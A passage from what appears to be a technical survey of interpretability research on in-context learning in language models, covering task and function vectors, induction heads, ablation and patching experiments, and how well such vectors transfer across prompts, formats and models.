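Xiong and colleagues then looked at the task vectors. In Llama-3 8B, vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the single tasks, at positions that matched the proportions of the examples. To test whether this position matters, they patched in a weighted average,

$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda)v_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

and varied $\lambda$. The model again divided its probability between the two tasks. However, it put more on irrelevant answers than with mixed examples, and the division followed $\lambda$ less closely. With vectors for writing numbers in German and Italian, irrelevant answers received a large share, though the two correct ones were usually still the most likely. An average of two vectors thus reproduces only part of what the model does with a mixed prompt. In ordinary use the mixture also ends quickly, because after the first token the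 model tends to continue with a single task.

The average of two vectors lies on the line between them, and the average of three lies inside the triangle they form. The sum for the last capital has weights of 1, 1 and −1. These also add up to one, but the negative weight puts the result outside the triangle, at the fourth corner of a parallelogram. A model's ability to mix tasks is therefore not evidence that it can use the composed vector.

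In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) study how small transformers trained from scratch mix task vectors. In one experiment, each training sequence consisted of rolls of one of several biased dice, and the model had to infer which one. Its state was roughly an average of learned vectors for the dice, weighted by each die's Bayesian probability given the rolls so far. If training had included enough different dice, the model used directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors for dice outside the training set. Yan and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a model can't accurately predict a wide enough range of new tasks while its states stay close to the space spanned by a few known task vectors. This suggests that arithmetic on known vectors can make a language model perform only some new tasks,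 though the proof concerns a much simpler setting.

### A task vector as one blended example

These experiments combine vectors for different tasks. A vector for a single task may itself be a combination, with one part from each example in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting the last token attend only to the query and one example at a time, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each example. They then fitted the full prompt's function vector as

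$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

with the same weights $w_i$ for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the fitted and actual vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and inserting the fitted vector recovered most of the original's effect. Some of this is built in, since a head's output is already a weighted sum over the tokens it reads. The weights also reflect the heads' preference for clear examples, which grows when examples can draw on one another. In one set of ten-example prompts, the share of attention on the three clear examples then rose from 32% to 61%.

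Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, go a step further. They propose that an inserted task vector is a blend of the examples and also works like a single example in the prompt that receives it. This would limit what it can express. Their argument starts from a simplified transformer without the softmax, which learns tasks of the form $y = Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix. From $n$ examples, one layer can estimate the matrix as

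$$\hat W \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

An inserted task vector supplies only one blended pair, $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, so the estimate becomes

$$\hat W \propto \bar y\,\bar x^\top, \qquad \hat W x \propto (\bar x \cdot x)\,\bar y$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector $\bar y$. It generally can't exchange two items. If $\hat W x = y$ and $\hat W y = x$, both $x$ and $y$ are multiples of $\bar y$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice gives $c^2 x = x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the two items must be identical or exact opposites.

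To test this, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses, so that a prompt might contain both "a → A" and "B → b". Each query still has one correct answer. They used the original LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and ten examples:

| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Both directions, examples | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
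| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Verb and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The two-way tasks are often harder for the model even with examples, so the drop from the one-way vectors exaggerates the effect. It is fairer to compare the vector's score with the few-shot score on the same two-way task. Across all eight pairs of inverse tasks tested, the vector reaches 51% to 67% of the few-shot score, but it reaches 98% for copying and 88% for antonyms. With letters, the model usually outputs the right letter, but whether it is uppercase or lowercase is unpredictable. Dong and colleagues see copying and antonyms as the two exceptions that the proof allows, $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

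The rank-one explanation can't be right as it stands, though the failures are real. A rank-one matrix sends every query to a multiple of one vector, so it could hardly turn 26 lower-case letters into 26 different capitals, but the one-way vector scores 0.91. It couldn't copy 26 letters either. The proof concerns one pair of items at a time, and a single rank-one matrix could handle many antonym pairs only if they all lay along the same line. The real model must get most of the mapping from knowledge stored in its weights and nonlinear layers, and the simplified transformer has no such knowledge.

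The vector also matches a single example less closely than the theory implies. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the vector alone scored 73.5% on translation tasks and 85.2% on grammatical ones, against 57.8% and 56.2% for one ordinary example. The two were about equal only on factual tasks. The vector blends ten examples, which may simply make it a better example than most. Dong and colleagues tried to overcome the limit by inserting a different vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt. This raised accuracy on the two-way tasks from 60.4% to 61.8% with one real example in the prompt, and from 70.4% to 72.5% with four. If rank were the main obstacle, several vectors should have helped more.

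A simpler explanation is that the prompt mixes two tasks. A prompt with "a → A" and "B → b" contains examples of both uppercasing and lowercasing, and its vector may lie between the vectors for those tasks, as in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues. The model would then produce the right letter, but in the correct case only about half the time.

The antonym result is compatible with the earlier argument that no fixed word offset can turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". Antonyms rule out addition but not a rank-one map, because multiplying by −1 twice restores the original. But switching the case of a letter twice also restores the original, and the vector fails on that task. Antonyms may differ because "opposite of" is the same relation in both directions, and Gemma-1 2B has learned a feature for it from ordinary text. "Translate into whichever language this isn't" is a conditional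 rule, which a model rarely needs. If so, a vector can carry a two-way task when the model already treats it as one task. This could be tested against the rank-one account by training a model on case-switching until it becomes routine, then extracting the vector again. The rank-one account predicts that the vector will still fail. Repeating the test with summed head outputs would show whether the limit applies to function vectors at all, since Dong and colleagues used whole states.

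## Whether the model itself relies on these heads

To test whether a model relies on function-vector heads when it works from ordinary examples, researchers have to disable the heads without inserting anything. Lasnier and colleagues did something similar with translation instructions, and Hendel and colleagues partly tested this by overwriting the state of a model reading examples of a competing task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) is the widest comparison, covering 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 (7B).

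### Disabling heads in ordinary prompts

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads, the older explanation for in-context learning. They scored every head as both types. A head's function-vector score is its average indirect effect. To measure its induction score, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. The score is the share of the head's attention during the repeat that goes to the token that came after the current token's first occurrence.

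In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads had no head in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score. Disabling the top induction heads therefore also disables some heads that carry the task, and the loss of those heads could explain any damage. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa.

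They used mean ablation on 1% to 20% of a model's heads and measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, so they did not choose the heads to suit the test tasks.

Without the exclusion, disabling function-vector heads did the most damage, but disabling induction heads also did more than disabling random ones. With the exclusion, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as disabling the same number of random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still cut it substantially. The gap between the two kinds of head widens with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, they matter about equally. The overall pattern was the same when the heads' outputs were set to zero or replaced with those of random heads.

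Models therefore need function-vector heads on intact prompts too, even for tasks that weren't used to find the heads. The damage probably doesn't come from losing a general signal such as "an answer comes next", because mean ablation keeps what the heads' outputs have in common across these prompts and removes what varies between tasks and between prompts.

A model can also depend on these heads even if their outputs transfer badly. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all 12 models they studied. Yet adding function vectors to shuffled-label prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy in most models but not in Pythia 2.8B.

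In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on three models of about 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer, another began training with four layers and grew by duplicating some of them, and the third ran one block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But removing induction heads reduced performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, so a model's reliance on each kind of head depends partly on how it got its layers.

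The small effect of induction heads could, however, be the result of some heads offsetting others, as Wang's writers and cancellers do. In another of Wang's settings, disabling both groups lowered the average margin of the correct label by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained an ordinary model with a billion parameters and found that two of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads, which attend where an induction head would, suppressed the token they attended to. That test used random sequences, so it is weak evidence about few-shot tasks.

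### Why earlier work pointed to induction heads

Olsson and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. With $L_i$ as the prediction error at token $i$, and the sign chosen so that higher is better, this is

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

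In most of the models Olsson and colleagues followed through training, induction heads formed during a short early phase, and most of this improvement appeared in the same phase. Changes to the architecture that shifted the formation of the heads also shifted the improvement. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced the improvement. For large models, they described their evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement as correlational and of medium strength.

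Yin and Steinhardt also measured how their ablations affected $\Delta$, using 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced $\Delta$ more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. So function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, and induction heads matter more for improvement over a long text, although both abilities are called in-context learning.

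The likely reason is that ordinary text often repeats itself. Şahin and colleagues found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training data by finding an earlier occurrence of the previous token and copying what came next. When they computed $\Delta$ only at positions where copying could not help, the sudden rise early in training disappeared. The results of Kapl and colleagues also fit this explanation. The damage from disabling induction heads grew with the position in the text, while the damage from disabling function-vector heads mostly levelled off.

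The test with random tokens also covers only one kind of copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words by meaning instead of single tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that these concept-level heads are responsible for translating words, while the token-level heads are vital for repeating nonsense exactly. Disabling the token-level heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied. Yin and Steinhardt's result therefore concerns token-level induction, and heads that copy meanings may still contribute to few-shot translation.

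### How the heads develop in training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight saved versions of each Pythia model from different points in training. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Induction scores rise sharply and then level off or decline slightly, whereas function-vector scores rise slowly until the end of training.

Few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about the time induction heads appear, well before function-vector heads mature, and then keeps improving. Something other than mature function-vector heads must therefore support the early gains. Induction heads are the obvious candidate, but the timing alone can't show that they are responsible.

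Many of the heads that end up with high function-vector scores look like induction heads at some stage of training, with induction scores as high as those of heads that specialize in induction. Their induction scores then fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that made the opposite change.

On one account, induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. Copying is easy to learn and helps the model at first, and some heads later switch from it to a more effective mechanism. This fits the evidence that induction heads turn into function-vector heads but not the reverse, that function-vector heads appear later in training and slightly deeper in the network, and that disabling pure induction heads in a trained model has little effect. It does not explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

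The alternative is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. On this view, the heads keep doing induction, but their attention is spread over several jobs, which lowers their measured induction score. That would explain why induction and function-vector scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object that disabling function-vector heads without a high induction score still does a lot of damage, which would be odd if the combination mattered. Their objection is weakened by the fact that they spared only the top 2% of induction heads, so many of the function-vector heads they disabled may still have had induction scores well above average.

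Neither account can be settled by watching ordinary training, since copying and few-shot ability develop together. Şahin and colleagues separated them by training a model with less reason to copy. They removed from the training objective every position $j$ whose last two tokens had already occurred together earlier in the text:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

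The model still reads these tokens but gets no reward for predicting them. A stricter version also removes positions where the earlier tokens were merely similar. Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks that require an answer from the model's own knowledge, such as capitals and plurals. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second test in which it never did:

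| Training | Tokens removed from the objective | Few-shot accuracy | Accuracy when no example contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| Copying suppressed | 31.7% | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Copying suppressed, stricter | 52.5% | 10.9% | 12.8% |

Suppressing copying reduced accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66%. Only one head ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Few-shot ability nevertheless appeared at about the same time in both models and ended at a similar level, or higher when the examples could not reveal the answer. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered more for these tasks than the heads with high prefix-matching scores.

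A sudden wave of induction heads is therefore not a precondition for function-vector heads. A weaker form of the precursor account remains possible, because the training reduced copying without eliminating it. The model trained with the stricter version copied even less and did worse on the tasks, but that version removed more than half of the training signal, so the drop is hard to interpret. The models were also weak. The ordinary one got 0.7% of antonyms right, and training stopped at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads appear in the Pythia models.

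### Learning a task without a portable vector

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains small transformers from scratch to see when task vectors form. In the main experiment, each task is a hidden list of six weights $w$. The model sees pairs of an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and has to predict the output for a new input. The model has three layers with four heads each, and no stored vocabulary or facts to draw on.

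The model did form a task vector. When the researchers took the state at an example output and inserted it into a run that contained only the new input, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The model did better when it could read the examples, so the vector captured only part of what it had learned from them.

The prompt's layout also affected whether a vector formed. One appeared when the input and output were adjacent and a placeholder token opened the prompt, but not when a separator stood between input and output, such as the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that a pretrained language model has already learned what an arrow means and summarises the task there, whereas a new model treats it as just another token. In deeper models, the vectors tended to be less distinct, apparently because the information was spread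 over more layers.

They then added a second training objective, which rewarded the model for predicting correctly from an inserted task vector. This made the vector nearly as good as a prompt with many examples, while accuracy with ordinary examples stayed about the same. Ordinary training had reached that accuracy without producing such a strong vector. At least in this simple setting, a model can evidently learn a task from examples without condensing all of it into one state that an experimenter can move.

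### A patch that works by the wrong route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which showed that a patch along a single direction can work by a route the model doesn't normally use, also gives the mathematics of how this happens. Let $v$ be a direction of length one, and let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be a component's activations on prompts A and B. Patching from A into B replaces only the part of $h_B$ that lies along $v$:

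$$h'_B = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

For this to change the answer as intended, the two prompts must differ along $v$, and a change along $v$ must be able to affect the output. The trouble is that these properties can come from unrelated parts of $v$:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

Only the disconnected part differs between the prompts, and only the dormant part can affect the output.

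A network with three hidden units is enough to show the effect. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the hidden units hold $(x, x, 0)$, and the output is the first unit plus twice the third. The third unit is always 0, so the first unit alone determines the output, which equals $x$. Patching along $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ from a run with $x = -1$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the hidden units from $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 0, -1)$. The output becomes $1 - 2 = -1$, so the patch flips it without changing the first unit. Replacing the second and third units completely gives $(1, -1, 0)$, and the output stays at 1.

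This also suggests that a direction within a component is suspect if it has a large effect but replacing the whole component has almost none. The same thing happens in GPT-2 small on sentences like "Lisa and Max went to the park, and Max gave a flower to", where the model should answer "Lisa". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites figures showing that patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

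The standard procedure for finding function-vector heads is less prone to this problem because it patches whole head outputs and doesn't search for a direction that gives the desired answer. Inserting the vector is riskier because it may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for anything that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and influences behavior under an intervention. Unnatural states are often harmless, because later layers may ignore whatever is unusual about them, but it is hard to tell the harmless cases from the misleading ones.

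Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this testable by building hidden pathways into four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each successful patch, they switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the patch had worked through the added pathways, which the model did not normally use on these prompts. They did this for about 1.4 million interventions on subject-verb agreement and on the choice between "he" and "she".

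On the pronoun task, two common measures of the patched state's distance from natural states did worse than chance at identifying the wrong-route successes, which tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen's better test was to force each neuron in later layers to stay within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of values was unnatural.

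The problem was much worse with directions found by gradient descent. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of these directions' successes depended mainly on those pathways. The problem seems rarer in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on subject-verb agreement did, but only when the search had to avoid the direction that normally carries the information. Liu and Chen did not test function vectors, and their check misses pathways whose neurons all stay in range.

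*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a more direct test on Gemma-2-2B. The tasks are abstract patterns in which the third item repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Adding the function vector for ABA raised zero-shot accuracy from 1% to 86%, while accuracy with random vectors of the same length was 0.5%. The researchers then disabled nine retrieval heads that the model normally uses to produce its answer, and accuracy with the vector fell to 13%. For ABB, it fell from 89% to 29%. If the inserted vector bypassed the model's normal mechanism, disabling these heads should not have lowered accuracy.

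This is good evidence against a complete bypass, with two reservations. The answer to these tasks is always an item in the prompt, so almost any way of producing it would have to retrieve that item. The researchers also multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, which made it much stronger than the signal the heads supply in an ordinary prompt.

### Month vectors that do a different task

A vector can also work through the model's usual mechanisms and still carry the wrong task. A 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B shows how easily this goes unnoticed. Its tasks shift a month forward by a fixed number $k$. With $k = 3$, for example, March becomes June and November becomes February. For each $k$ from 0 to 11, the experimenters built function vectors from selected heads in the usual way, first using examples drawn from all 12 months and then using examples drawn from smaller sets.

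The vectors passed three common checks. The model could do the tasks from the examples. Vectors built from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Inserting the vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26, and even the worst vector made the correct answer about three times as likely.

What exposed the problem was reading the months that the model actually produced. With vectors from the smaller sets, it mostly named a month next to the one in the prompt, whatever $k$ was. The experimenters turned this into a score, the share of correct answers minus the share of adjacent months. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the two are the same or nearly so. A score of 1 means that the vector always performs the intended shift, and −1 means that it always gives a neighbor:

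| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Score of the inserted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

Average accuracy hides this because a neighbor is sometimes the right answer. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, the average would be 3 out of 12, or 0.25, close to the 0.26 that the experimenters measured. The similarity check doesn't reveal it either, because it measures only how consistently the procedure produces the same vector. Vectors from the smaller sets were slightly more consistent than those from all 12 months.

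The experimenters tried 672 combinations of settings on the faulty vectors and none gave a positive score, so a bad choice of layer or strength doesn't explain the failure. Because every set used the same number of examples, they attribute the failure to the small number of distinct months in each prompt. "Next month" and "previous month" are common in ordinary text, while "seven months later" is rare. The heads may therefore default to the common tasks when the examples are ambiguous. The experiment covers only one model and one family of tasks, so it doesn't show how common faulty vectors are elsewhere.

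The last two columns give the most telling comparison. With examples from January to June, the model shifted months correctly at least 83% of the time, including months not shown in the examples. The vector from the same prompts mostly produced neighboring months. The model therefore got the size of the shift from something other than the averaged outputs of the selected heads, perhaps from other heads or from rereading the examples in later layers.

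## How prompt format, task and model limit the transfer

The month vectors apparently failed because the prompts used to build them included too few different months. Changing only the format of a prompt can also change what its vector does. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson built function vectors for the same concepts from three kinds of prompt. The vectors built from open-ended questions and those built from multiple-choice questions pointed in almost completely different directions.

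### The same concept in three formats

The study covers seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories ("apple" is a "fruit"), causes and effects ("rain" makes things "wet"), translation, past tenses and plurals. It uses three prompt formats. One is the usual list of English pairs marked Q and A, with five examples, and another is the same kind of list in French. The third has three multiple-choice questions as examples, each with four options, and the model answers with a letter. One antonym example offers "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal" for the word "unveil", and the answer is "(d)". The models are Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

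Opiełka and colleagues ranked heads by their average indirect effect over all three formats and summed the outputs of the top heads, at most five, to form each vector. In the larger Llama model, vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to zero when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for different concepts had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. The difference between formats remained when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, so the form of the answer doesn't explain it.

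They conclude that a function vector encodes something like "antonym in a multiple-choice question" and not just "antonym". The similarities alone don't establish this. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part $f$ with length 3 and a concept part $c$ with length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular to each other. Two concepts in one format, and one concept in two formats, then have the similarities

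$$\cos(f + c_1,\, f + c_2) = \frac{9}{10} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos(f_1 + c,\, f_2 + c) = \frac{1}{10}$$

These numbers are similar to the measured ones, even though the concept part here is identical in both formats. A low similarity can therefore mean that the concept part changes with the format, or only that it is small compared with the format part. Subtracting each format's average over the seven concepts would remove most of $f$ and help distinguish these two cases.

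Another of their experiments suggests that some of the signal carries over between formats. They recorded head outputs in one format and patched them into prompts in another format whose examples no longer showed the concept. In the larger Llama, the best head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in open-ended English prompts by 0.23 on average. Outputs from open-ended French prompts raised it by 0.41. But when the receiving prompt was multiple-choice, no head's output raised the probability by more than 0.02. Perhaps the model relies on other heads to find the right option, as it does when it picks the fruit out of a list of objects.

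### Heads that track the concept in any format

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a concept in the same way whatever the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of the study's 1,050 prompts. They then checked how well these similarities line up with a simple yes-or-no table of which pairs share a concept:

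$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\Big(\cos\big(a_{\ell j}(p),\, a_{\ell j}(p')\big),\; \mathbb{1}\big[p \text{ and } p' \text{ share a concept}\big]\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all pairs of prompts. A head scores high if its outputs on two antonym prompts are similar, even when one is in French and the other is multiple-choice, and if both differ from its outputs on plural prompts. The researchers call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

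Few of these heads are also function-vector heads. The two top-20 lists share at most four heads in any model. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, the two top-100 lists share six, where about two would be expected by chance.

To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers used prompts with conflicting examples. Each prompt has three examples of one concept, then two English-French translations, then a new word, which models tend to translate. Adding a vector for the first concept, multiplied by 10 or 15, should make the model apply that concept instead. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B on its own gave the start of the French "salé" a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points, after the researchers added an antonym vector:

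| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", both reasonable French opposites of "salty". So the function vector from French prompts did transfer the antonym task, but it also transferred the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly transferred the brackets around the answer letters.

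Some of the French may come from the receiving prompt, in which the last two answers are French. Vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. The vector may make foreign-language answers more likely in general, while the prompt determines which language. The effect was substantial in the two larger models and negligible in the smaller ones.

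Across all the concepts, function vectors had larger effects when they came from open-ended English prompts, the format of the test. Their effects were often smaller when they came from the other formats, especially multiple-choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on the source format. The researchers measured this consistency by comparing the model's predictions after adding vectors from different formats, and the predictions were more similar with concept vectors. But a vector with no effect would get a perfect score on this measure, so part of the concept vectors' advantage comes from being weaker. The "salty" example is more convincing because the concept vectors there are nearly as strong as the function vectors. Some of the consistency also comes from choosing heads that were stable across these formats.

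A more serious limitation is that concept vectors can't start a task. They had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts. They seem to strengthen a task already in the prompt, with the prompt determining the form of the answer. When the test used Spanish examples, concept vectors from English prompts made the model favour the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" ("dead") for "vivo" ("alive"). To move a task into a prompt that gives no hint of it, an experimenter still needs function vectors, which can also carry over features of their original format.

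### Why rewording a question does less damage

Nadaf's vectors, by contrast, lost little accuracy on most tasks when the wording changed, but the changes in wording were much smaller. For example, "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =" both name the task and call for a single English word. When Todd and colleagues tested 20 other templates, which did not name the task, accuracy fell by about 15 to 18 points.

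The two studies also built their vectors differently. Nadaf subtracted the average zero-shot state for the same template, which removes much of the layout. Opiełka and colleagues inserted raw averages, so everything the heads output in a multiple-choice prompt, including its layout, was carried into the new prompt.

The directions of two vectors are also an unreliable guide to whether they will have the same effect. In Nadaf's data, the similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in transfer accuracy after accounting for the task. The English and French antonym vectors are presumably quite similar, since both come from open-ended prompts, yet one produces "sweet" and the other "sucré". Later layers may respond mostly to a small component of the vector, while cosine similarity mainly reflects the rest.

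### Thirty-six models

Da Silva and colleagues tested 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and each of French, Spanish, German and Italian, in both directions. They measured how much of a model's own few-shot performance a vector recovers:

$$\text{peak recovery} = \max_{n,\,\lambda,\,\ell}\; \frac{\text{zero-shot accuracy with the vector}}{\text{accuracy with five examples}}$$

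The maximum is over the number of heads $n$, the strength $\lambda$ and the layer $\ell$. The default version keeps the strength at 1 and tries only two numbers of heads, though it still searches all layers. Task vectors have only the layer to search. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs that reached various shares of five-shot accuracy:

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
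|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, full search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Da Silva and colleagues report that function vectors recover few-shot performance in 20% of cases by default and in 52% after tuning. They count performance as recovered when the model's score with the vector is at least 90% of its few-shot score. A model that scores 60% with five examples has to reach 54% with the vector, while one that scores 10% needs only 9%, so a case can count as a success even when the model can hardly do the task.

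The 52% is also generous because of how the settings were searched. For a model with 32 layers, the full search covers 2,048 combinations of settings, and each task has only 50 test words, so the best score will be partly luck. The search also allows up to 1,024 heads, which is every head in a typical model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Success with that many heads is weak evidence that a small set carries the task. Even with this wide search, the vector failed to reach half of five-shot accuracy in about a quarter of the pairs.

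The number of heads a vector needs varies widely. For the capitals task in GPT-J, two of the 448 heads were nearly enough. For the same task in Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector had little effect with fewer than 128 of 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512. The researchers also varied the vector's strength, so the extra heads probably did more than lengthen it. The heads with the largest effects were much the same across tasks in GPT-J but varied in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the early evidence for a small, shared set of heads comes from GPT-J, which seems to be unusually consistent.

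Translation out of English did notably worse than other tasks in many models. It did badly with 2 to 32 heads and better with 64 or 128, while most other tasks, including translation into English, worked best with relatively few. This may be because a short list of heads chosen on shuffled-label prompts contains mostly the heads for meaning that Lasnier and colleagues found, and few of those for the target language.

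Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models (base models turned into assistants by instruction tuning and similar steps), particularly where the base model had done badly and when the vector included many heads. Task vectors worked worse in post-trained models. Nadaf's vectors, like task vectors, come from whole states, but they improved with instruction tuning in all three model families, by 0.07 to 0.21 on average. One difference is that Nadaf added the vector to the existing state, whereas a task vector overwrites it. Post-trained models may depend more on something in the state that overwriting removes, although nobody has tested this.

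Da Silva and colleagues compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, context length and other architectural features, but found no pattern that predicted which models respond. Size helped with task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors did not always work well in large models, and were especially weak in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

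Some of the failures probably come from how researchers build and insert the vector. For each of the six tasks they tested in Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues found at least one combination of head selection and vector construction that gave an accuracy of 0.60 to 0.97. These tasks included translation and currencies, on which the summed vectors had done poorly. A low score with the standard method is therefore weak evidence that a model has no transferable signal for the task. However, picking the best of several methods after seeing the results tends to overstate accuracy, and a researcher with a new task can't know in advance which method will work.

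### The token just before the answer

Even in a model where the transfer works, success depends on where the signal is taken from. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the tokens that recur in every example of a Q and A prompt, which are the letters "Q" and "A", the colon after each, and the line break between them. They copied a token's whole state from an eight-example prompt onto the same token in a zero-shot prompt, at the layer that worked best. The main experiments used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and 14 simple tasks, including antonyms, capitals, French and picking items from lists.

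Only the colon right before the answer reliably induced the task. For the other tokens, accuracy was close to zero on most tasks. Yet once the prompt contained at least one full example, linear classifiers could identify which of the 14 tasks it showed almost perfectly from any of these tokens. They also did well on a set of nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, so they were not relying only on words typical of each task.

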